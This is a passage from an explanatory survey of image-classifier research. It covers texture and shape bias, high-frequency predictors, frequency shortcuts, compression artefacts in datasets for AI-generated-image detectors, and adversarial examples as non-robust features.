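Hermann and colleagues tested whether network architecture makes shape hard to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made up of many copies of a smaller letter, where the large letter is the "shape" and the small one the "texture". Both networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the researchers looked for the cause of the texture bias in how networks train on ImageNet.

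They found that data augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training, had the largest effect. Replacing random crops with a crop from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise also raised it, and combining these changes raised it further. The last column of the table gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

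| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, to predict how far a picture had been rotated, had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels. SimCLR, another label-free method, trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly, and it gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's effect.

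A network that classifies images by texture can still retain information about their shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. It identified the shape in 66.2% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

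- Style transfer copies more than texture. The combined pictures also take colours and small pieces of outline from the texture picture.
- The texture spreads into the background, so the texture class fills more of the picture than the shape class does.
- The icons that people clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they cut textures to fit the silhouettes of objects and left the background white, the networks preferred texture less strongly. They considered these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated. In another control, people told to choose the texture still often chose the shape. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but it doesn't rule out an influence from the icons.

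Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either. They suppressed features one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy, instead of putting features in conflict. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares; a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. Converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. The people chose from written names instead of icons.

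The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant patches of a picture. CLIP is a transformer trained on pictures with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
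| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 27.6% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with modern methods more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept under that disruption. CLIP's results were closest to people's, but some other recent networks still depended heavily on local shape, such as EfficientNet, which kept only 24.0% of its accuracy in the same test.

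The 79.5% is probably higher than it would be for typical pictures, because the researchers mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. It depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes.

### How much each treatment removes

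Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments only reduce a feature and can also affect others. By their measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left all of the texture and about 18% of the shape. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but shuffling appears to be the harsher treatment. The larger loss of accuracy from shuffling could therefore partly reflect how much shape it removed, and not only how much the network depended on shape.

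Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. To check their effect, the researchers drew the edges from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with only the edges added and 0.07 with full shuffling, so the edges explain only part of the loss. The paper lists two other limits. Some newer networks had trained on alterations similar to shuffling, which may have made them more resistant to it. The people saw each picture only briefly and chose from a small set of categories, so their results may not reflect everyday vision.

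In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) also removed one cue at a time but found the opposite pattern. They reduced texture with a diffusion process that spreads colour along edges but very little across them. To disrupt shape, they divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, scored 98.9% on the original pictures, 32.6% with reduced texture and 84.8% with disrupted shape.

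In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the average cell covers about 1,570 pixels and a square of the 6-by-6 grid about 1,390, so the size of the pieces doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. But the irregular cells don't form a regular grid of straight edges, and filling them at random can show an informative part of the object several times. The diffusion process may also remove more texture than the bilateral filter does.

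Heinert and colleagues' measure of shape bias ranked 43 models much as the cue-conflict test did, with a rank correlation of 0.905. The correlation fell to 0.268 when they shuffled a regular 8-by-8 grid instead of using irregular cells. Of the several methods they compared, the one they adopted agreed best with the cue-conflict test, so the agreement supports that test less than it would have if they had chosen the method beforehand.

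### Preference and dependence

Even if researchers could remove each cue perfectly, conflict and suppression tests would measure different things. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence as in the cow and camel example. Cat fur adds 3 to the log-odds of "cat" against "elephant", a cat's shape adds 2, and elephant skin subtracts 3.

| Picture | Log-odds of "cat" | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|
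| Ordinary cat | 3 + 2 = 5 | Cat, 99% |
| Cat with elephant skin | −3 + 2 = −1 | Elephant, 73% |
| Cat without texture | 2 | Cat, 88% |
| Cat without shape | 3 | Cat, 95% |

This classifier always follows texture when the cues conflict, so its shape bias is zero, yet it loses no accuracy when either cue is missing. A conflict test shows which cue is stronger, so it is more relevant to something like a cat-shaped cushion with an elephant-skin print. Pencil drawings lack the usual texture, so the more relevant test for them is a suppression test, which shows whether the remaining cues are enough.

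This distinction alone can't reconcile the findings on ResNet-50. In the example, texture is the stronger cue, so removing it reduces confidence more than removing shape, but Burgert and colleagues found that disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more. One possible reason is that the cues were not removed equally. Another is that the two papers define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, even a crowd of bottles that each have an outline. Burgert and colleagues would count those outlines as local shape. A network that recognises objects by small parts could therefore appear biased towards texture in one experiment and reliant on local shape in the other.

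The standard ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when images were cut into nine large squares and shuffled, so it seems to rely more on local parts of an image than on how they are arranged. It is less clear whether fine surface patterns or small contours matter more within those parts.

### Whether less reliance on texture improves generalisation

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying more on shape makes networks more robust. They tested this with ImageNet-C, a set of pictures altered with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7 (lower is better), and training on ordinary and stylised pictures together lowered it to 69.3. But a strong shape bias was not enough to improve the average, since the network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% and scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary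 one.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether shape bias predicts how well networks generalise, using 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. Networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on ImageNet and similar test sets. Shape bias did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged pictures. Networks with more of it were somewhat better at recognising sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures, which is unsurprising because these lack the usual textures.

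The pattern was different for adversarially trained networks, which developers train on pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. These networks' performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. The ones that did best on sketches and similar pictures, and against deliberate attacks, had a shape bias of about 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these networks had nearly identical training settings and that correlations across the collection can't establish causes.

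Studies that compare different architectures have found more favourable results for shape. Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across 16 high-performing models. Heinert and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.793 between cue-conflict shape bias and robustness to image damage. Gavrikov and Keuper argue that such comparisons mix the effect of shape bias with other effects of the architecture. Heinert and colleagues found a higher correlation with robustness, 0.951, when they replaced shape bias with a network's average accuracy on images with reduced texture and images with disrupted shape. Some of this correlation is to be expected, since both treatments are themselves forms of image damage, but it suggests that being able to use either cue may matter more than preferring shape.

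### When texture is the intended feature

For some tasks, designers want a network to use texture. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests on everyday photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images (which show land from above), using five datasets of each. The remote-sensing networks relied most on texture. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. The medical networks depended more on colour, although this varied between datasets and could not apply to the greyscale chest X-rays.

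*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) shows that encouraging a network to use shape can make it less accurate on some tasks. The researchers compared a standard network with a version whose filters covered a wider area, which encourages it to use shape. Both had trained on ImageNet, and only the final layer was retrained for each new dataset. The shape-biased version scored 3.1 percentage points higher than the standard one on sketches and 4.3 points higher on anime faces, but 26.5 points lower on dog breeds (45.0% compared with 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines, and their coats help distinguish them. The datasets were small, and the dog pictures came from a subset of ImageNet, so the loss may differ in size on other datasets.

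Skin texture is a good cue for a program that counts elephants in wildlife photographs, but it fails for one that must also recognise drawings and toys. Texture can fail even when designers intend the program to use it. For example, a program that recognises farmland by rows of crops may fail after the harvest if all its training pictures show summer fields.

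## High-frequency patterns that people cannot see

A network receives the exact value of every pixel, so besides visible textures such as fur and elephant skin, it can learn from variations too fine or too faint for people to notice. People can't find these predictors by looking through a dataset, so researchers split the pictures into frequencies instead.

### Splitting a picture into frequencies

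Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls over a given distance. A clear sky changes slowly across a picture and consists mostly of low frequencies, while hair, gravel and the grain of a camera sensor contain high ones. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. For a greyscale picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, with brightness x(w, h) at column w and row h, the component for a wave with k cycles across and l cycles down is

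F(k, l) = (1/√(WH)) × Σ x(w, h) e^(−2πi(kw/W + lh/H))

where the sum runs over all pixels and i is the square root of −1. The size of this complex number gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's position. An inverse transform turns the components back into the picture.

To filter a picture, researchers arrange its frequency components on a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre, set some to zero, and apply the inverse transform. A low-pass filter keeps only the components within a distance r of the centre, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter keeps the rest, which leaves outlines and grain. The two filtered pictures add up to the original. The choice of r determines which components count as "high-frequency". In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the components beyond r = 4 include much of the visible detail, but those beyond r = 12 are barely visible.

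### A checkerboard one grey level deep

A pattern that people cannot see can predict a label perfectly. Suppose a dataset contains greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255 and a label y of +1 or −1. Each picture is a uniform grey plus independent random noise at each pixel, with a standard deviation of 20 levels. We then add y × c(w, h) to every picture, where c is a checkerboard that alternates between +1 and −1 from each pixel to the next, so the label sets the sign of the checkerboard. This changes each pixel by one level, so nobody would see the checkerboard under the noise. A guess at the label from a single pixel would be right only 52% of the time.

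A program can combine all the pixels by multiplying each one by its checkerboard value and averaging:

T = (1/50,176) × Σ c(w, h) x(w, h) = y + average of the noise terms

The grey background cancels out. Averaging over 50,176 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 20/√50,176, or about 0.09. T is therefore close to +1 or −1, about 11 standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the wrong label about twice in 10²⁹ pictures. Apart from a constant factor, T is the Fourier component F(112, 112), the highest frequency such a picture can contain. If the test pictures were made the same way, a classifier using this component would get a perfect score on them.

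Random cropping, a common step in training, could disrupt this cue. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel reverses the checkerboard's sign, so random cropping would leave the sign unrelated to the label. But a checkerboard that appeared in only one of the two classes would still predict the label after cropping.

In real photographs, unlike in this noise model, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, cite earlier findings that the power of a frequency f in natural images is roughly proportional to 1/f^(2−η), where η is usually small. With η = 0, the checkerboard's frequency has about 1/25,000 of the power of the slowest waves. If the noise in the example had this spectrum but the same overall variation, the checkerboard would be about 45 standard deviations from zero instead of 11. Faint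 patterns are therefore easiest to detect at high frequencies, where the rest of the picture interferes least.

A low-frequency pattern of the same strength would be almost useless. If every pixel were one level brighter for one label and one level darker for the other, the cue would be as reliable as the checkerboard under the independent-noise model. But if the average brightness of real photographs varies with a standard deviation of 30 levels, the cue is right only about 51% of the time. The power law holds only on average. Sharp edges and sensor grain add power at high frequencies, and compressing a picture may erase a pattern as faint as the checkerboard.

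### Networks tested on filtered pictures

Jo and Bengio tested whether networks depend on such statistics by filtering the 32-by-32-pixel pictures in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and CIFAR-10. They made a low-pass copy of each dataset, with r = 4.25 for SVHN and r = 11 for CIFAR-10, and another copy with the same randomly chosen 10% of frequency components removed from every picture. The filters left some visible flaws, but Jo and Bengio judged that people could still easily recognise the objects. They then trained a 200-layer network on each of the three versions, including the unfiltered one, and tested each network on all three. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10.

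| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested on low-pass copy | Tested on randomly filtered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass copy | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered copy | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on randomly filtered pictures had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. On SVHN, no gap exceeded 8 points. A 92-layer network had similar gaps, so greater depth made little difference.

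A network trained on the low-pass pictures had an error rate of only 7.1%, so they still contain nearly everything needed for the task. The network trained on the originals made more than three times as many errors on the low-pass pictures, so it must have learned to use something that the filter removed or altered. It can't have relied on that alone, because it still classified 77% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

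Training on all three versions reduced the largest gap to about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on SVHN. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the networks anything more abstract about the objects, and suspect that another filter could produce a new gap.

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes eight CIFAR-10 pictures, each split at r = 12 into a low-frequency part that looks almost identical to the original and a high-frequency part that people can barely see. A ResNet-18 classified all eight originals and their high-frequency parts correctly, but got all eight low-frequency parts wrong. If people would give the original and the low-frequency part the same label, a network that labels them differently must be wrong about one. The paper uses this to explain why accuracy and robustness can conflict. On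 such a picture, the network is right only because it uses information that a barely visible change can remove.

They chose these eight pictures to illustrate the point, and such cases appear to be unusual. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on filtered CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Filter radius r | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
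|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% |

At r = 12, the network was right on 81.5% of the low-frequency pictures and only 15.9% of the high-frequency ones. The two studies used different networks, but this gap in accuracy is large enough to suggest that the eight pictures are exceptions. Lin and colleagues conclude that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

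Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of pictures, then tested them on the original pictures. At r = 12, accuracy was 75.2% after training on low frequencies and 10.0% after training on high ones. A network that has seen only high frequencies may fail on complete pictures simply because they are unfamiliar, so the 10.0% doesn't mean that high frequencies contain little information about the label.

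Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this problem by applying the same filter to the training and test pictures. With severe high-pass filtering, networks still scored over 50% on ImageNet, although the remaining features were invisible until the researchers rescaled the pictures. With severe low-pass filtering, which left only blobs of colour, networks scored over 30%. High frequencies alone can therefore predict the label quite well, but networks trained on complete pictures seem to make limited use of the highest ones.

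### When networks learn from high frequencies

To find out what makes a network use high frequencies, Lin and colleagues added high-frequency energy to CIFAR-10. In one version, each class had its own filters, so the added pattern helped predict the label. In the other, all classes shared the same filters. They then tested the networks on only the frequencies beyond r = 10. The network trained on class-specific patterns scored 79.0%, the one trained on shared patterns scored 20.4%, and a network trained and tested on unmodified pictures scored 43.2%. The added energy improved accuracy at high frequencies only when it helped predict the label.

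In another experiment, Lin and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They chose the cut-off so that people would see the first picture, but labelled the combination with the class of the second. A network trained on these combinations scored 64.2% on the frequencies beyond r = 12 in ordinary test pictures, four times the standard network's score. The network could evidently learn from high frequencies when the low ones were misleading.

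Networks usually learn low frequencies first. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the loss was at first most sensitive to low frequencies, and this sensitivity shifted to higher ones over about 20 passes through the training data. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that networks learn in this order, and suggest that low frequencies predict the labels more reliably because people chose the labels based on what they could see.

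The combined pictures test that explanation, because their low frequencies pointed to the wrong class. The network still learned from those frequencies early in training. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the greater energy of low frequencies, which fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on features that are larger in the input. An unintended predictor at high frequencies is therefore less likely to be learned early in training, but it can still influence the final network if it predicts the label well enough.

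Results on one dataset may not apply to another. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) find in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### Noise, fog and blur

The frequencies a network uses affect which kinds of image damage it can tolerate. Yin and colleagues measured this by adding a single wave of fixed strength to each test picture and recording the error rate for every frequency. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had a similar effect.

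The same trade-off appeared with realistic damage. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural picture, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies. The table compares an ordinary network, one trained on noisy pictures, and one trained with AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations originally selected for accuracy on undamaged pictures.

| CIFAR-10 test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | AutoAugment |
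|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 types of damage | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 25 points but lowered it by 18 points on foggy pictures and 25 points on low-contrast ones. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every type shown, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the comparison fair.

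Frequency does not fully explain these results. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This should have prepared the network for fog if only frequency mattered, but its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suggest that this is because natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones.

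Şirin and colleagues, whose study of tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces appeared earlier, found a similar trade-off when they pushed networks towards higher frequencies. They first removed one group of frequencies at a time from the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. For ground surfaces, removing the lowest group reduced accuracy by 28 percentage points, and by as much as 47 when the researchers shrank the pictures to a quarter of their original width.

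Networks that depend so heavily on a few low frequencies are vulnerable to anything that changes those frequencies. Even mild fog cut accuracy on some of these tasks by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test pictures raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But the retrained networks relied more on fine detail and were more vulnerable to damage that affects it. Under blur, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on whether the gain from better features outweighed the extra sensitivity.

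### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) found shortcuts in both low and high frequencies, some corresponding to textures and others to shapes or colours.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues began with four artificial datasets. Each had one class whose pictures contained only one frequency band, from the lowest in the first dataset to the highest in the fourth. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four. They conclude that networks first learn the most distinctive frequencies, whether low or high. The evidence is less clear for the fourth dataset, because pictures that contain only the highest band also lack all the lower ones. The network could have recognised the class by this absence without learning any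 high-frequency pattern.

For photographs, they used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and measured how much the network's loss increased. They then filtered every test picture to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class. It suggests a shortcut when the network still recognises the class after this filtering but also assigns many pictures of other things to it.

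| Network and class | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other pictures assigned to the class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised pictures, Siamese cat | 98% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, container ship | 70% | 22.9% |

The zebra shortcut corresponds to the stripes. The network classified a picture of zebra-patterned clothing as "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. Training on stylised pictures, a way to reduce reliance on texture, removed the zebra shortcut but introduced a shape-based one for Siamese cats. A larger network, ResNet-50, reduced the zebra shortcut but had one for airliners.

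To measure the effect on new data, the researchers built a test set of drawings, toys, sculptures and other images related to the ten classes. It contained horses in place of zebras, since horses have a similar shape but no stripes. ResNet-18 classified only 2.9% of the horses as zebras, which the researchers count as a failure to learn the zebra's shape. But this is weak evidence of harm, because a program that recognises zebras should reject horses. The clothing is a better example, since designers would not want the program to classify it as a zebra.

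Removing frequencies one at a time can miss groups that matter only together. In the 2025 study of ImageNet mentioned earlier, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio searched for useful groups directly. They found strong shortcuts for six of the ten ImageNet-10 classes, while the earlier method found them for two. On the full ImageNet dataset, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when only about 5% of the frequencies remained. The other frequencies had evidently been interfering with recognition. Less worryingly, one of the networks had many strong shortcuts but also used other information and performed well on damaged pictures. A network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies does not necessarily ignore everything else.

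### Detectors of AI-generated images

In some tasks, the model is supposed to learn an invisible pattern. Software that detects AI-generated images often has to rely on faint traces left by the generator, because the images can look entirely real. It is difficult to ensure that a detector learns those traces and not some other invisible difference between the real and generated images in its training data.

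In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found mismatched file formats in GenImage, a large dataset that combines photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files. JPEG saves space by rounding the frequency components of small blocks of pixels, which leaves slight traces. The generated pictures are PNG files, which store every pixel exactly. A detector can therefore separate the two sets by looking for signs of compression, and can score well this way on a held-out test set with the same file formats. Five other datasets they examined had a similar mismatch.

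When the researchers compressed generated test pictures, ResNet-50 detectors classified many more of them as real. Compression could have destroyed the generators' traces, so they also tested photographs of faces stored without compression, which contain no such traces. The table gives the accuracy of a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney. Lower quality settings mean stronger compression.

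| Real photographs | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100% |

The photographs were equally real in every row, so the detector must have treated compression as evidence that a picture was real. It could therefore mistake generated pictures on social media for real ones, because platforms routinely compress uploads.

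Picture size was another clue. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, while ImageNet photographs vary and are most often around 450 pixels on each side. The detectors resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves different traces depending on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors were less accurate on real photographs close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on. For example, a detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from BigGAN recognised most photographs as real but did worse on very small ones.

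The researchers then built a training set in which the real and generated pictures had the same compression quality, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects. Matching the pictures this way reduced the set from about 320,000 to 75,000. The researchers trained detectors on pictures from one generator at a time and tested them on pictures from all eight generators.

| Detector | Average accuracy, original training data | Average accuracy, matched training data |
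|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The detectors' accuracy improved by 11 to 12 points with less than a quarter of the data. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers compressed the generated test pictures for the new detectors to match their training. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, a generator with the same output size, which suggests that the shared size had inflated their original score.

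Matching the compression and size of real and generated images doesn't remove every unintended difference between them. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion learned from LAION pictures, while the real photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. They recommend training a detector on the same real pictures that the generator learned from.

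Researchers have since changed how they test detectors. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs, so that readers can check whether a method depends on compression. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test set of real and generated pictures without JPEG compression, and 10,000 GenImage pictures with matched compression. It also controls for subject matter by including test sets whose fake pictures were generated from automatic descriptions of the real ones.

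In 2026, Şirin and colleagues used a sample of 35,000 GenImage pictures for one of their tasks and found that removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy there too. If the sample keeps the original file formats, their networks may also have learned to detect compression, which would make the result weaker evidence of how generated pictures differ from photographs.

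## Whether imperceptible predictors are real features or artefacts

A pattern that people cannot see may be a real feature of the classes, like a faint grain in cat fur, or an artefact of one dataset, like the compression traces in GenImage's photographs. Only a real feature is likely to keep predicting the label once the model is in use.

Most of the debate concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An adversarial picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a network may confidently classify it as a frog. Many researchers treated such mistakes as faults in the network, caused for example by overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that the alteration often reverses a pattern that really predicts the label.

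### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays correlated with the label after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

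E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the worst small changes make its average correlation with the label negative.

The one-level checkerboard from the previous section is such a feature. Its value T is close to y, so its usefulness is about 1. Changing each pixel by two levels can reverse the checkerboard, which brings the worst-case value to about −1. By comparison, suppose a classifier tells day from night by average brightness, which is 150 in every day picture and 50 in every night picture. The scaled feature is (brightness − 100) / 50. Changing every pixel by two levels shifts it by only 0.04, so its worst-case value is still 0.96.

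Ordinary training favours any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, because the training pictures are altered so that those features predict the wrong label.

### Two altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a "robust" version of CIFAR-10's training set. For each picture x, they took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer produced almost the same output as it did for x. They then gave the adjusted picture x's label. The features this network uses should then predict the label, while anything left over from the random starting picture should not. As a control, they made a "non-robust" set in the same way with an ordinary network.

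They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on real CIFAR-10 pictures. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over a picture changes each value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
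|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original set, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing the data alone made ordinary training produce a much less vulnerable network, so the vulnerability must depend partly on the data.

The relabelling experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored the altered picture with the new label. To a person, nearly every picture in the new set looks mislabelled. The new labels were random in one version of the set, while in the other each class took the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled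 "frog". The table gives accuracy on unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing scores 10%. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, and 118 of the 203 are dogs.

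The argument from the fixed-rule version has five steps:

1. The alterations are too small to change the robust features, which still point to the original class.
2. Every robust feature therefore teaches the wrong lesson. A network that relied on them would classify an ordinary dog as a frog.
3. The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, far more than by guessing.
4. It must have learned this from the alterations, so they contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary pictures.
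5. The alterations changed an ordinary network's answers, so ordinary networks use these patterns too.

Two further results support the argument. The new network followed the fixed rule, for example by labelling a dog "frog", on only 16.2% of test pictures, so it relied more on the alterations than on the visible object. When an adversarially trained network was used to make the alterations, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the labels correct and 65.5% following the rule. An adversarially trained network responds little to small changes, so the alterations made with it carried little information.

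### Leaked features and copied networks

Step 1 is doubtful when the new labels are random. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small alteration can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the alterations restore a weak one, since pictures relabelled "cat" now average +0.1 and those relabelled "dog" average −0.1. Under the fixed rule, a dog relabelled "cat" has the value −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

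Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten simple, provably robust features. A classifier limited to these features scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures after training on the randomly relabelled set, but 6.8% after training on the fixed-rule set. Robust features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% in the random version, but Goh found no such leakage behind the 43.7% in the fixed-rule version.

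Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objects that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those pictures with the wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

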